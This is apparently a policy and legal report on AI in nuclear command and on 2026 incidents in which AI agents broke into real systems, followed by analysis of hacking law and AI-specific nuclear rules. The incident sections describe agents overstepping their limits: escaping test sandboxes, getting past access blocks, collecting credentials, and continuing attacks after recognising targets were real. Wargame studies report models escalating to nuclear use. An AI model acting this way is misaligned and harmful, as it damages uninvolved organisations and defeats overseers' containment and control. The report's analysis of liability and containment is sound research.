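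Random advice is a severe test of deference, and people still deferred to the robot. The test is also unrealistic, since no military would knowingly field such a system and crews would probably notice its errors over time. The participants were students and online volunteers, and the images were hard to make out, so some of them may have reasonably assumed that the robot could see better than they could. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that making an independent judgement first protects people from deferring to a machine, because these participants judged first and then gave up their answers. Recording the first judgement helps only if somebody else can see it and ask why it changed.

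No published experiment appears to have tested how serving warning officers or senior officials respond to a missile alert with and without AI advice. Evidence about ordinary people and Patriot crews points in the same direction, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a nuclear command post.

### Experiments in which models play the leaders

Many of the frightening headlines come from a different kind of experiment, in which language models make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each govern a fictional country for two simulated weeks. Each day, every copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models in a neutral scenario, one that began with an invasion and one that began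 with a cyberattack.

All five models escalated to some degree, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. Arms races were common but nuclear strikes were rare, although Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that almost all the models preferred to escalate aggressively, even to the point of launching nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in being helpful and safe, which no sensible military would use as an adviser. All five models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

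In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

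At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Large strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models faced no real consequences, and the game put them in a serious crisis where backing down meant losing. No group of people played the same game for comparison, so the 95% figure may partly reflect the game's design. In a separate study, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with more than a hundred national security specialists in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the specialists' overall but differed significantly on particular actions.

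These experiments bear directly on whether to let a model decide on nuclear use, but hardly anyone proposes that. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a president asked a model for advice. An adviser with the same habits might offer harsher options or describe compromise as defeat, and the deadline result is worrying because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. But a human can ignore a reckless adviser, and people who see a model recommend a nuclear strike may trust it less. To learn whether the model's habits affect human decisions, someone would have to give people advice from such a model and compare their choices with those of people who received none.

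*AI nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about automation bias in nuclear command, used language models in place of people in a survey experiment. This method is cheap and could help in designing a study with human participants, but it can't replace one because a model imitating a survey respondent has no experience of fatigue or fear.

### How AI could improve warning

The argument for using AI in the warning system is serious, and the history of false alarms partly supports it. Faulty equipment and misread signals caused the alarms of 1980 and 1983. Agahi describes software that could search sensor readings for unusual patterns and alert operators when an instrument is malfunctioning. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recorded launches. The malfunction software would have been useful in 1980, and the heat comparison might have helped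 Petrov in 1983 if its examples had included sunlit clouds.

McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects large benefits for detection and early warning. Vaddi argues that faster analysis could give a president a few more minutes, which matter when the choice is between retaliating at once and waiting to see whether the attack is real. Specialists at a February 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute also discussed ways AI could reduce nuclear risk, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* takes a similar position.

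Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and make warheads safer, but he thinks that much faster decisions or less human involvement in launches would probably do more harm than good. His position and Cotton's are closer than they sound, since both allow for using AI to filter sensor data better. They differ over whether leaders would get to use the time saved to deliberate, and Cotton's wish to "accelerate decision-making" gives Shanahan some reason for concern.

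An enemy's use of AI could also shorten the time available for a launch decision. If AI helped the enemy find submarines or mobile missile launchers, a government that feared losing these weapons would have more reason to fire them quickly. Horowitz argues that stability will mainly depend on whether each side's forces could survive a first strike. Lin makes the related point that silo-based missiles are so vulnerable that a president may feel pressure to launch them on warning. A country without them could wait when an alarm was doubtful, whatever software produced it. Such choices about weapons quite possibly matter more for human control than any choice about AI.

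### What would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement could be tested. A military could randomly assign trained warning crews to three versions of the same simulated alerts. One group would see separate sensor feeds without AI. A second would see the feeds and record a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. The third would see only the AI's combined picture. The alerts should include attacks, false alarms that the AI correctly identifies and, most importantly, false alarms that it mistakes for attacks.

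The experimenters would then compare how often whole crews accepted a false alarm, how often they rejected a real attack and how long they took. Testing officers individually would miss the shared errors described earlier. Repeating the exercise over a year or two would show whether crews used the time saved to think or commanders began to expect faster answers.

Such a study could detect a large effect but could not prove that the system was safe enough. If crews handle $n$ independent false alarms without accepting one, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

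$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 200 would take about 600 alarms without a failure. Sixty crews could handle ten alarms each, although the same crew's responses would not be fully independent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 alarms without a failure, which is hardly practical with human crews. Crews in an exercise also know that no missiles are coming.

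If crews with AI caught its mistakes about as often as crews with separate feeds caught the same false alarms, that would be good evidence that a human launch decision protects the warning stage. If the crews with AI did much worse, a president's sole authority would not make up for it, because the president would be relying on those crews. Leaders would need a separate test, because choosing among options is a different task from reading a radar screen.

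The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard assessment that several defence and nuclear agencies would write together, with Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office in charge of implementing it. Experiments of this kind could provide quantitative data for the assessment. But in March 2026, Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI affected the judgement of the people already using it. A former senior military official suggested that nobody had set up such monitoring in the rush to deploy the models.

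## Whether hacking law reaches what an AI agent chooses to do

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to attack those targets. None of the agents was doing a penetration test for a client, but each company had given its agents a lawful task, and the agents entered systems whose owners had not agreed to it. The cases therefore show how far hacking law reaches when an AI agent, rather than a person, chose the target.

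### The Medicare portal, June 2026

The earliest OpenAI intrusion was the last to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

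The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence "at this stage" that it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

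OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, at an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Albanese's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived, and he announced it on 24 September. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems. The consequences so far have been mostly political: a taskforce, a rapid review and more support for an AI safety law planned for 2027.

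### Hugging Face, July 2026

The July intrusion began with a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI asked its agents to break into pieces of software inside a closed environment and recover a hidden answer from each. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure what the models could do. The agents could install software through one internal service but were supposed to have no other route to the internet. They exploited flaws in that service, got out of the closed environment and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

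OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents were so persistent. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Many agents already had the answer to their task but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

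An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though agents running the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that the agents used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

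Accounts differ on how long this took. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face's own timeline of 27 July, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The whole campaign therefore lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. This fits OpenAI's dates for the compromise of the production systems, 11 to 13 July. Most of the activity fell on a single day, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out, which may explain the shorter figure.

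Hugging Face itself detected the intruder, announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, activity in OpenAI's own network set off an alarm there. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. By early July agents had taken over the internal software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. The company says the leaders who handled the repair did not understand the message board's significance.

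On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve evidence and stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. They said it might have broken state and federal laws, such as consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reports that Alabama issued its subpoena on 24 August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the conduct could be considered a federal crime. California opened an investigation that month and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. None of these steps is a charge or a lawsuit.

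### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left the connection open.

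In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

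Anthropic started the review on 23 July, sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

### An agent that moves from system A to system B

Suppose the retailer authorises a test of its online shop, system A. The testing firm tells its agent to test only the shop, but the agent moves on its own into the payment server, system B, whose owner has not agreed to the test. Alston & Bird call a very similar case the most challenging of their three scenarios. The other two involve a user who orders a break-in and a user who gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking.

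To convict the testing firm under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to show that the firm gained access to B, that the access was unauthorised and that it was intentional. Some of the damage offences also involve recklessness.

Authorisation is the easiest of these to settle, because the retailer cannot consent on the supplier's behalf. It is more arguable if part of B is open to everyone. A defence lawyer could argue that the Medicare portal's public interface meant the gate was open in the *Van Buren* sense, but this looks weak on the reported facts. An agency that lets the public request statistics has not invited anyone to read the server's internal files, and the agent had already met several blocks.

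### Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who gained access

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a court has to treat its access as that of a person or a company. The closest appeals court decision comes from a dispute over Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025. According to Mondaq, a federal trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site on 9 March 2026, relying on a 2016 ruling that a platform can revoke a company's access even if the platform's users have consented.

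The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court answered it only on the facts before it. It mattered that the assistant ran in the browser on the user's own machine, so Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could count as having accessed the computers itself.

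Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, Mealey's reported on 20 August (*Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The panel had ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide Amazon's claims.

The decision helps somewhat with system B. If whoever sets an agent to work is the one who gains access, the testing firm accessed B and the developer of the underlying model has a good defence. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer was also the user, so there is little question of which one gained access.

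But the shopper wanted the assistant on Amazon and had a valid account there, whereas the testing firm never wanted its agent in B, and neither the firm nor the retailer had permission to be there. The idea that a person enters a site through their software fits a shopper whose assistant follows instructions better than a firm whose agent has ignored them. Many agents also run on their provider's servers, and the court did not decide that situation.

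Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that location is a poor basis for the rule in any case. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider would inherit its user's permission unless it used the visit for its own purposes. This works well for shopping. Under Wu's approach, too, the firm in the test had no permission to enter B, because the retailer had none to pass on. But the approach does not settle who entered B, since an agent that strays may be serving neither its user's purposes nor its provider's.

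### Why the recklessness offence does not close the gap

Even if a court treats the firm as having entered B, the basic CFAA offence requires intentional access, but the firm intended its agent to break into A. An outsider who steered the agent into B through prompt injection would have the necessary intent, but no outsider did so in this example. During the Hugging Face attack, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized". That would be strong evidence against an employee who wrote it, but under present law the agent's statement is at most evidence of what a person reading the log could have learned.

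A prosecutor might argue that the firm was wilfully blind to what its agent was doing. The Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, which is harder to prove than recklessness. Wilful blindness substitutes for proof of knowledge, and a court might not accept it as proof of intent. A firm that failed to watch its agent would probably escape liability.

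The warning of 27 June shows how difficult this could be. OpenAI's responders knew that agents were misusing its internal network and let the run continue. That is good evidence that the company knew of a risk, but poor evidence that anyone there intended an attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. Different employees also knew different facts, and American courts disagree about whether to combine what employees separately know when deciding what a company knew.

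Cohen and colleagues say section 1030(a)(5)(B) has a built-in recklessness standard. They argue that a company could be liable if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software and left it some connection to the outside world. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A testing firm that did not intend to enter B has therefore not committed this offence, however careless it was about what the agent might break there.

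The damage requirement is another obstacle, because an agent that only copies files may not have impaired any data or system. Hugging Face has a better case than most victims, because the agents created new processes on its systems and it had to rebuild compromised machines. In the Medicare case, the clearest candidate for damage is one small test file.

### Morris and Bowen

The best argument that the CFAA reaches further comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of the internet worm's author. Morris tried to limit how often the worm copied itself but misjudged the rate, and machines crashed. He did not choose those machines individually, but he wrote the program to find and enter computers where he had no account.

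A prosecutor could therefore argue that a firm can intend a break-in without having a particular machine in mind. On this argument, a firm that releases an agent to break into whatever stands between it and a goal intends each break-in, just as Morris did. The argument would work well against someone who told an agent to get a document by any means, but less well against the testing firm, which told its agent to stay in the shop.

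In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, Porsche sent a remote software update to a customer's car and caused damage it had not intended. A federal trial court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it did not find that Porsche had broken the law. As in *Morris*, the defendant meant to gain access but not to cause the harm, whereas system B's access is itself accidental.

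Both cases support liability only if a court defines the intended act broadly, as launching software that breaks into computers, regardless of which computers the firm had in mind. The argument would be stronger for OpenAI's test than for the Medicare research task, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. But the company had meant them to do it in a closed environment, and courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit resolved "any ambiguity" in the CFAA against liability. A court could extend *Morris* to stray agents, but that would be a real change in the law.

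### The same test under British law

The gap in British law lies instead in what the firm must know. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act says that the intent to gain access need not be directed at any particular computer, which settles a point that *Morris* leaves open to argument. A prosecutor could say that a firm running a hacking agent intends to gain access to whatever the agent attacks. But both section 1 and the recklessness offence in section 3 also require knowledge that the intrusion was unauthorised, and a firm that believed its agent was still in the shop lacked that knowledge. Australian law is similar. Section 478.1 of its Criminal Code covers access to restricted data only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* also considers privacy law, though that is unlikely to matter for the Medicare portal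 if the agent saw no personal information.

Hanstock doubts whether the retailer's permission covers attacks that the agent devised itself, and this doubt applies even while the agent is inside system A. The position is worse if the firm rents its agent from another company and has no right to pass the permission on, because the agent might then be in the retailer's systems without valid consent from the start. A firm that honestly thought it had permission would still lack the knowledge needed for an offence, but its insurer or client might take a different view of the contract.

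A court would also face Hanstock's problem of attributing an attack to one of many short-lived sub-agents. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard this can be. Agents in separate tests posted stolen credentials for each other, and some repeated attacks that others had invented. OpenAI could reconstruct much of this because all the agents were its own. If agents from three testing firms had interacted on system B, each firm would have held only part of the record.

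Hanstock treats irreproducible results as a problem for the client's report, but they would also affect a trial. A prosecutor who reran the test to show that the firm should have expected the agent to leave the shop might see it stay there. That one run would not prove much for the defence either. Both sides would need many runs and would end up arguing about how often the agent leaves the shop.

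### Negligence

The owner of system B has a better chance in a civil court, unless it relies on the CFAA's civil action, which has the same gap. In a negligence claim, the owner would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care and carelessly caused a loss that the law compensates. It would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, and in California, AB 316 prevents the firm from using the agent's autonomy as a defense.

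Foreseeability has become easier to prove since July 2026. A firm that runs a hacking agent with no network limits can hardly claim that its leaving the test was unforeseeable. Similarly, Alston & Bird say that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis in criminal cases. The law is therefore likely to be weaker against the first accident of a given kind than against later ones.

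Anthropic's review allows a rough estimate of the risk. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which sounds too rare to plan for. But if each run has probability $p$ of ending in a stranger's system, the chance of at least one intrusion in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

or about 35% for 10,000 runs. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, $pL$, where $L$ is the loss. If an intrusion costs its victim $1 million, the expected harm is about $43 a run. A network filter that costs $5,000 to set up and always works would therefore pay for itself after about 120 runs. The loss and the price of the filter are invented, and four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, so they were not independent. Still, a firm that runs agents all day would find it hard to defend leaving the filter out.

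The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than proving carelessness. Courts in Britain and many American states restrict claims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing passwords may count as purely financial, and it is often most of what the victim has lost. A contract usually avoids this restriction, but the payment company has no contract with the testing firm.

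The victim also has to know about the intrusion and want to sue. When Anthropic published its review, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The company that ran the agent also holds most of the evidence. Blumenthal's office, citing the New York Times, told OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of an outside audit and released data on only one week.

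The table gives the likely position of the testing firm in the example, depending on what it knew and did.

| What the testing firm did | Hacking offence | Civil claim by the owner of B |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to enter B | Yes, in the United States and Britain | Strong, including under the CFAA |
| Found the agent in B and let it continue | Probable from that point, but untested | Strong |
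| Knew the agent had left earlier tests and ran it again without a filter | Doubtful and untested | Strong in negligence, if the loss is recoverable |
| Took sensible precautions, which the agent defeated through an unknown flaw | Almost certainly none | Weak |

The Hugging Face case has features of the last two rows. OpenAI had isolated its test, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, but earlier agents had already got out through the same service. Anthropic apparently had no such warning, but its position would be weakened because neither it nor Irregular had checked whether the supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet. Too little is public about the Medicare task to place it confidently.

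### What had to happen before the intrusion

Faster prosecution would not have helped any of these victims. Mythos 5's package did its damage in about an hour, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare intrusion. Hacking law can deter people from breaking into a system, but none of the people involved appears to have been considering it.

Most of the measures that could have stopped the agents were ordinary. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped, and that Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Both companies had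 left those protections off to measure what their models could do. After the attack, OpenAI initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment, which slowed its research.

Someone made each of those choices in advance, and a law could apply to the choice itself. Current hacking statutes require a knowing or intentional intrusion, so a company that skips containment checks commits no offence if its tool stays contained, and may commit none even if the tool escapes. A legislature could make these checks compulsory for automated attack tools and penalise anyone who skipped them, whether or not the tool escaped.

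## AI-specific rules for nuclear command and what they add

Nuclear command has several rules written specifically for AI, most of them American, while hacking law has almost none for AI agents. The nuclear rules mainly address who decides to launch, which the older locks and procedures already control well. Few apply to the warning data and advice that reach a president, where the older controls are weakest.

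### The Pentagon's autonomy directive

The oldest of these rules is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds everyone in the department who develops, tests or uses weapons with autonomous functions. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

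The Directive does not require a human in the loop. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may be true of current practice.

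The Directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must perform reliably in realistic tests, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department can waive the review for urgent military need, but the U.S. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to report waivers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive.

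The Directive adds little to the older nuclear controls. The Air Force's software manual already requires two separate human affirmations before a launch signal, which is much stricter than the Directive's standard of "appropriate" judgement. A missile-warning filter does not engage targets, so it falls outside the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. An AI adviser in a nuclear command post would be an agent that proposes courses of action to commanders, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where the Directive would place such agents.

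### The 2024 nuclear ban and NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, published as *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A framework issued with it barred national security agencies from certain uses of AI, including any that would remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

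The word "informing" made this broader than a ban on AI launch authority, because it also covered missile warning and intelligence. But an officer who accepted every AI classification would presumably still have counted as being in the loop.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the 2024 framework and its nuclear ban, although NSPM-11 does not name the framework or mention nuclear weapons. NSM-25 had ordered the framework, the White House released the two together, and NSPM-11 directs officials to write a new governance policy on the same subjects.

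The administration seems to have removed a nuclear safeguard while arguing about other issues, and nothing public suggests that anyone set out to repeal it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes NSM-25 for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC attacked the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, where it stressed civil liberties.

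It may also have restored the ban in secret. The new governance policy and a classified annex were both due by 3 September, and either could contain a nuclear provision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, also committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, in almost the same words as the framework. The review predates NSM-25, so NSPM-11 probably did not affect it, but Trump's officials need not follow it.

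NSPM-11 adds AI-specific rules that cover nuclear command. It requires AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it requires agencies to test it. Controllability here means that people can monitor a system and correct it. These duties apply to a warning filter as much as to an armed drone, so NSPM-11 has better coverage than the Directive. But the duties are hard to enforce. EPIC points out that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions. The technical duties are almost as general. Like most presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 gives nobody outside the government a right to sue.

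### The overdue rewrite

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by the same date, 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance dated 30 November for a headquarters due to take charge of the military's scattered drone programmes by October 2027. The article does not mention a reissued Directive. If Congress does not pass the legislation the new command needs, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

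The Pentagon could have finished the rewrite without publishing it. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days of changing the Directive.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in June that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried because the military wants weapons it can rely on. This is a reasonable expectation for drones, because the people using them see them fail. It is less reassuring for missile warning, because a filter can work perfectly every day for ten years without anyone learning how it would handle a real attack.

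An annual review helps the rules keep up with AI models. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date six months after it is written. But the review also makes the rules less durable, because officials can use it to loosen a rule that has become inconvenient.

### Section 1638 and the 2026 bills

Congress has passed one provision about AI and nuclear weapons, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defence act. It declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and lists three of them: the way weapons function, the checks that a command is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

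Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which is a weak kind of law. It sets no penalty, attaches no condition to any budget and requires no reports to Congress. A court would be very unlikely to enforce it. But a president cannot repeal it with a memorandum, so since June 2026 it has probably been the firmest public American commitment on AI and nuclear weapons.

The wording of the human-action requirement covers how a president's decision is carried out better than it covers the information behind that decision. Another part of the section supports using AI in early-warning networks and calls only for "particular care" that it does not expose strategic forces to compromise. An AI tool that persuaded a president to launch in response to a false alarm could fully satisfy the human-action requirement, because people would still carry out the order.

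The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stronger rule in June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would also require records of how autonomous weapons select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could be more useful than the ban if it covered nuclear warning, because much of the argument about warning depends on a few incidents from before 1984. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

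In July, Liang called the draft's path through Congress uncertain. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon more discretion and have it update its own directive. No final text appears to have become law by early December.

Two other Senate bills go further in places:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) would ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee left out of its draft. This would close the gap that the Air Force's human-intent test leaves for targets proposed by software. A ban that was too broad could also stop planners from using AI to notice that a target list was out of date.
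- Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander accountable for each engagement, however much AI contributed to it. It covers weapon systems in which AI recommends targets or courses of action, but a separate program that drafts options for a president might not count as part of a weapon system.

Schiff's bill also requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later secretary could not weaken the legal duty by rewriting the principles. Fixing the date in this way would suit nuclear rules too. A statute would make this protection firmer than the similar one OpenAI claimed for its Pentagon contract.

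### Would a launch ban weaken deterrence?

The Senate committee's ban was preceded by the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2023. The bill would deny federal money for any nuclear launch by an automated system without meaningful human control. Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel with decades in nuclear operations, and Adam Lowther, who worked on nuclear issues for the Air Force, argued against it in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*.

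McGiffin and Lowther argue that an enemy has less to fear from launching a first strike if it might kill American leaders before they can respond. Hypersonic weapons are reducing the time to respond, so the United States may need to change the order of its procedure from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct". A president would choose responses to particular situations before any crisis, and AI would help carry them out if those situations arose. McGiffin and Lowther compare this to a medical directive that tells doctors what a patient wants if the patient cannot speak. They also doubt that Russia or China would copy American restraint.

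The argument has some force, because a threat to retaliate is less credible if it depends on one person surviving the next fifteen minutes. But it holds only if the United States has no other way to retaliate after a successful surprise attack. Missile submarines at sea exist for this purpose, and they are very hard to find. McGiffin and Lowther say the submarine fleet is widely vulnerable but give no evidence. Measures such as airborne command posts and procedures for passing authority to a surviving officer also protect command while leaving people in charge. Even Perimeter, which McGiffin and Lowther describe as launching missiles automatically, left the last step to duty officers, according to the best-known account.

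A pre-planned nuclear response would be more vulnerable to false alarms than a medical directive. Doctors can examine a patient before following the directive, and they usually have time to get a second opinion. The nuclear response would depend on software correctly recognising the situation the president had in mind. In 1983 the satellites falsely reported five launches with high confidence, and a plan to "respond if the sensors confirm an attack" would have needed a definition of "confirm" strict enough to exclude that report.

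McGiffin and Lowther also say that the act would only codify existing policy. If so, Russia and China already have little reason to expect an automated American response, and the act would weaken deterrence only by removing the small chance that a future president might change course. The two objections are consistent, but each weakens the other.

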